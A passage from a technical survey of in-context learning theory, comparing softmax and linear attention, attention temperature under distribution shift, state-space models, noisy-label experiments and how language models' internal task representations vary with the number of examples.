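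Linear attention with the same A has exactly this limit. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* shows that the outputs and gradients of softmax attention approach those of linear attention as prompts get longer. The convergence result for linear attention therefore carries over to softmax training on long prompts, though the theorem gives no minimum length.

In the paper's experiments, which used d = 5 and label noise of variance 0.1, linear attention had a lower error than softmax attention at every prompt length. The gap narrowed as prompts got longer, which supports the predicted limit.

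How fast the two converge depends on the size of the attention scores. Yang (2026), in *Gaussian Self-Attention at Long Contexts*, measures this size by h, the largest singular value of H^{1/2}AH^{1/2}. For Gaussian tokens, the mean squared difference between softmax attention and its limit falls as M^(−p), apart from slower factors, with

$$p=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\sqrt{1+4/h^2}-1}{2}\Big\}.$$

| Score size h | Exponent p | Increase in prompt length that halves the difference |
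|---|---|---|
| up to 0.71 | 1 | 2 times |
| 1 | 0.62 | 3.1 times |
| 2 | 0.21 | 28 times |
| 3 | 0.10 | 960 times |

Large scores slow convergence because they put most of the weight on a few examples. The average error comes mostly from rare cases in which an unusually large query is paired with an outlying example. If the scores grow in proportion to √(log M), the difference doesn't vanish.

A regression layer can avoid the slow regime. If its scores are small, it can multiply the output by 1/h to restore the right slope. For noise-free labels, A = hI and signal variance 1, Yang's exact limit for small scores then gives an error of

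$$\frac1M\,(1-2h^2)^{-d/2}\Big(\frac1{h^2}+\frac1{1-2h^2}\Big).$$

For d = 5 the minimum is about 19/M, at h = 0.35, compared with 6/M for linear attention. Cui and colleagues' formulas gave the same 19/M for one softmax head. For d = 20 the minimum is about 60/M, compared with 21/M. In high dimension the ratio tends to e, about 2.7, so one softmax head needs almost three times as many examples as linear attention for the same accuracy, although both errors fall as 1/M. The slow rates matter more for heads that pick out a few specific tokens.

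The limit changes somewhat when inputs aren't Gaussian. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* proves that for elliptical distributions, which are linear transformations of rotationally symmetric ones, the output still points in the direction that the covariance determines. But the output's size also depends on the query, so the layer is no longer exactly linear. For a fixed query whose scores have variance at most 1, the paper bounds the squared error by a constant times tr(H)/M, even if the inputs are weakly dependent. Yang's slower rates are consistent with this bound because they average over all queries, including the rare large ones.

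### Attention temperature

Dividing all attention scores by a number T, the attention temperature, changes how the layer weights its examples without retraining. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* analyses this for an approximation to softmax attention that keeps the weights normalised but is linear in the scores. The error is then a parabola in 1/T. Suppose that test inputs have variance c² in every direction, tasks have variance ψ² and labels have noise σ². For a layer with Γ = γI, the best temperature is

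$$T^*=\gamma\Big(c^2+\frac{dc^2+\sigma^2/\psi^2}{M}\Big).$$

γ/T* is the weight that training on the test distribution would have produced. T* rises with larger inputs and noisier labels, and noise matters less on longer prompts. For linear attention, the exact Gaussian moments give the same expression with d + 1 in place of d.

Temperature can therefore fully correct a change in scale. In the earlier example with inputs three times as large, d = 20 and N = M = 40, the error was 42.3 times the signal variance. Setting T = 9 brings it back to 0.34 times the signal variance, its value without the shift. Temperature can only partly correct a change in orientation, because it scales all directions by the same factor. When the input variances of 1 and 2 are swapped, the best temperature lowers the error on a long prompt from 75% of the signal variance to 18%.

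The paper's simulations, with d = 50, agree with its formula. However, their weights come from a formula that imitates ridge regression but leaves out the regularisation for input sampling. At M = d, the best temperature without a shift is then about 2, whereas for the trained matrix γ*I it is 1. Part of the improvement in these simulations therefore comes from correcting the weights.

The researchers also tested GPT-2 on linear regression and report that the conclusions carry over to its full architecture. They then gave Llama2-7B, a language model from 2023, science questions from the SCIQ dataset with solved examples, some of which had wrong but relevant answers. One experiment varied the number of examples while keeping 60% of the answers wrong, and another varied the share of wrong answers across six examples. Changing the temperature in all layers improved exact-match accuracy, and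 the best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers.

That direction agrees with the theory, but the experiment doesn't test the formula, because the researchers chose the temperature by a rule of thumb, the ratio of the variance of the attention scores to their mean. The mechanism may also differ. In linear attention, a higher temperature makes the prediction smaller. In softmax attention, it spreads the weight over more examples, which can help the other examples outweigh a wrong answer without making the prediction smaller.

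### State-space models and lookup

State-space models keep only a running state of the prompt, in which older examples usually fade. Arda and colleagues compare them with attention by cumulative regret. This is the extra error compared with the best possible predictor, summed over all steps as the prompt grows to T examples. For H = I and ψ² = 1, the best one-layer models have regrets of about

$$d\sqrt{(d+1+\sigma^2)\,T}\quad\text{(state-space)},\qquad \frac{2}{\sqrt3}\,d\sqrt{(d+1+\sigma^2)\,T}\quad\text{(linear attention)}.$$

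The term d + 1 + σ² appears here too because both models average the same products of label and input. Attention's regret is 15% higher, and the gap widens when the signal is concentrated in a few directions.

This result depends on how the attention layer averages the examples. In the paper, the layer sums over a window of fixed length L and gives each example a weight proportional to 1/L, even when the prompt has fewer than L examples, so its early predictions are much too small. With d = 20, σ² = 1 and T = 10,000, the regrets are about 9,400 and 10,800. If the layer divides by the actual number of examples and uses γ = 1, its regret is at most about 4,300 and grows only as log T. The paper notes that normalisation can lower the regret of both kinds of model.

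Single-layer versions of practical models showed matching tendencies. Arda and colleagues trained a LLaMA-style transformer and Mamba-2, a state-space model, on two simple estimation tasks. Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's regret when the best weights were uniform, and the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's regret when they decayed exponentially. Starting each model from initial parameters that favoured the other pattern largely closed both gaps, so the gaps come mostly from what the models learn easily rather than what they can represent.

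The softmax becomes essential when a task requires lookup. In another experiment, a key in the prompt, one of 32 possible, indicated which earlier input to use. A two-layer transformer without softmax stayed far below the best possible performance, even though it kept its nonlinear feedforward layers. The same transformer with softmax did much better. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the width the softmax transformer needed for good performance stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed rose rapidly. Linear attention of any fixed depth provably fails on such tasks, whatever its width, according to the accompanying theorem.

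The results also depend on the format of the prompt. The standard theory puts each input and its label in the same token, but in text they occupy different tokens. When Arda and colleagues separated them by 16 steps, a one-layer transformer performed little better than a predictor that ignores the prompt. A two-layer transformer worked if its first layer could reach back far enough to pair each label with its input. The one-layer formula can therefore describe only the step after this pairing.

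### Trained transformers with noisy labels

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models on 20-dimensional linear regression and then added noise to the context labels. With about 20 examples, the error of least squares rose sharply, while the transformer's error kept falling. Ridge regression also avoids this peak, so the result fits the view that deep transformers approximate regularised regression. The experiment doesn't test the risk formula for a single linear layer, because that formula describes a different model, which has much higher error than the deep transformer on prompts without noise.

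They also estimated how large the noise parameter σ could be before it noticeably affected the transformer. The limit was 0.45 for Gaussian noise and 1.10 for uniform noise, which makes the variance at the limit five or six times as large for uniform noise. In the risk formula, the noise matters only through its variance, and this is true for every predictor that is linear in the labels. If the estimates are accurate, the transformer must respond to the labels nonlinearly.

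The apparent weakness of transformers against multiplicative noise comes at least partly from the choice of units. Cheng and colleagues conclude that transformers handle this type badly, as the limit was only 0.23. But multiplicative noise scales with the answer, whose variance here is 20, so a parameter of 0.23 adds noise of variance 1.1, five times the Gaussian limit of 0.2. At σ = 1 the noise is as strong as the signal.

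Training with noise reduced accuracy on clean prompts only a little in the 12-layer models, but noticeably in a three-layer model.

*Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) examines both the accuracy of transformers trained to classify points from labelled examples and the algorithm they learn. With clean labels, their weights carry out a form of mean shift, which repeatedly moves points towards weighted averages of similar ones. The researchers then gave each label a 0.3 probability of being replaced with a random wrong class. Accuracy remained comparable to standard methods, and the weights fell into the same groups with the same roles. This is good evidence that noisy labels need not change the learned algorithm. The result supports the importance of averaging but not the particular regression formula, because mean shift changes the representation of the inputs from layer to layer.

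The flipped-label experiments in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* use the linear predictor x^⊤Γu with a logistic loss. The results confirm how that predictor behaves in high dimension but provide no evidence about softmax attention or deeper models.

### Bias and variance inside language models

Researchers can measure how a language model's internal states vary, even though its error doesn't split neatly into the terms of the risk formula. Jiang and colleagues did this for Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J, DeepSeek-Coder and the state-space model Mamba. They used ten simple tasks, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, converting a letter to upper case or returning the last item of a list. Each task had 100 prompts, and each prompt usually contained 15 examples. They recorded the state at the final token, just before the model answers.

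In the early layers, states from the same task became more alike and states from different tasks moved apart. In later layers this reversed, as the model combined the task with the query to produce an answer. The pattern was absent from a randomly initialised model and developed during training.

At the layer where the states were most alike, the variance between prompts fell roughly as 1/K, where K is the number of examples in the prompt. The bias, measured relative to the model's own limit for infinitely many examples, also fell roughly as 1/K. Inserting the average state from many prompts into a prompt without examples gave higher accuracy than inserting the state from a single prompt. This suggests that part of the variation between prompts is error in the model's representation of the task.

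The variance falls as 1/K, like the input-sampling and label-noise terms of the risk formula. This alone is weak support, because the variance of almost any average of independent examples falls as 1/K. The bias fits the formula less well, since a fixed linear layer has no bias under this definition. Jiang and colleagues obtain a 1/K bias from a different linear attention layer, in which the query also attends to itself and its influence fades as examples are added. Their theorem explains the trend but contains no task vector, input covariance or label noise, so the measurements don't test the risk formula.

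DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy hardly changed when up to 40% of the examples were wrong, but fell rapidly beyond that. We would expect some tolerance from a simple average, because wrong answers that are unrelated to one another mostly cancel. With 40% of the examples wrong, 60% of the signal remains, compared with 20% when 40% of binary labels are flipped.

A wrong example near the end of the prompt did more harm than one near the beginning, and later correct examples partly repaired early errors. This directly contradicts the linear model, because the order of the examples doesn't affect the prediction of a layer that weights them all equally.

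### Learning a task or recognising one

The main objection to applying these results to language models is that a model may have already learned the task in training and use the examples only to identify it. DeepSeek-Coder's training data, for instance, surely included upper-case letters and lists. This objection led Garg and colleagues to train on numbers.

The theory partly supports this objection. A language model's internal states have thousands of dimensions. Given 15 noise-free examples of an arbitrary linear task in 4,000 dimensions, ridge regression would still have an error equal to 99.6% of the signal variance. No method can do better on average when the tasks are Gaussian and have no preferred direction. A model that succeeds with so few examples must have narrowed down the possible tasks during pretraining.

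However, a model with such prior knowledge can still estimate the task from its examples. If the possible tasks lie in a known subspace of five dimensions, the low-rank formula predicts that a linear attention layer with 15 clean examples leaves only 25% of the signal variance. The layer uses pretraining to restrict the task to the subspace and averages the examples to locate it there. We would expect this combination to produce a smooth fall in variance as examples are added, like the one Jiang and colleagues measured. But the same fall would also occur if a model gradually became more certain about which of a few known tasks it faced.

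Flipped labels can help separate the two explanations. The larger Llama models in Shi and colleagues' experiments lost accuracy as more labels were flipped, so they were at least using the labels. But a model could also recognise "the usual task with its answers reversed" as a task it already knows. A stronger test would use an unfamiliar rule that the model could work out only from the examples.

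Other accounts describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference about a hidden task, or attribute it to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The Bayesian account is compatible with the linear theory, since ridge regression is exactly Bayesian inference when tasks are Gaussian. Induction heads are harder to reconcile with the theory because they need attention that picks out a few tokens. In that case, softmax attention approaches its linear limit slowly, and linear attention fails at lookup.

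The strongest evidence for the solvable model comes from predictions that also held in softmax transformers. These showed double descent at a number of prompts that grew roughly as d², and their transition from old to new tasks depended on k/d, as in the linear theory. But those transformers were small and trained only on regression. The experiments on language models, including the question-answering tests with retrieved examples, varied the number or quality of the examples. The dimension of the task and the covariance of the model's internal inputs were unknown, so these experiments could test the direction of an effect but not its predicted size.
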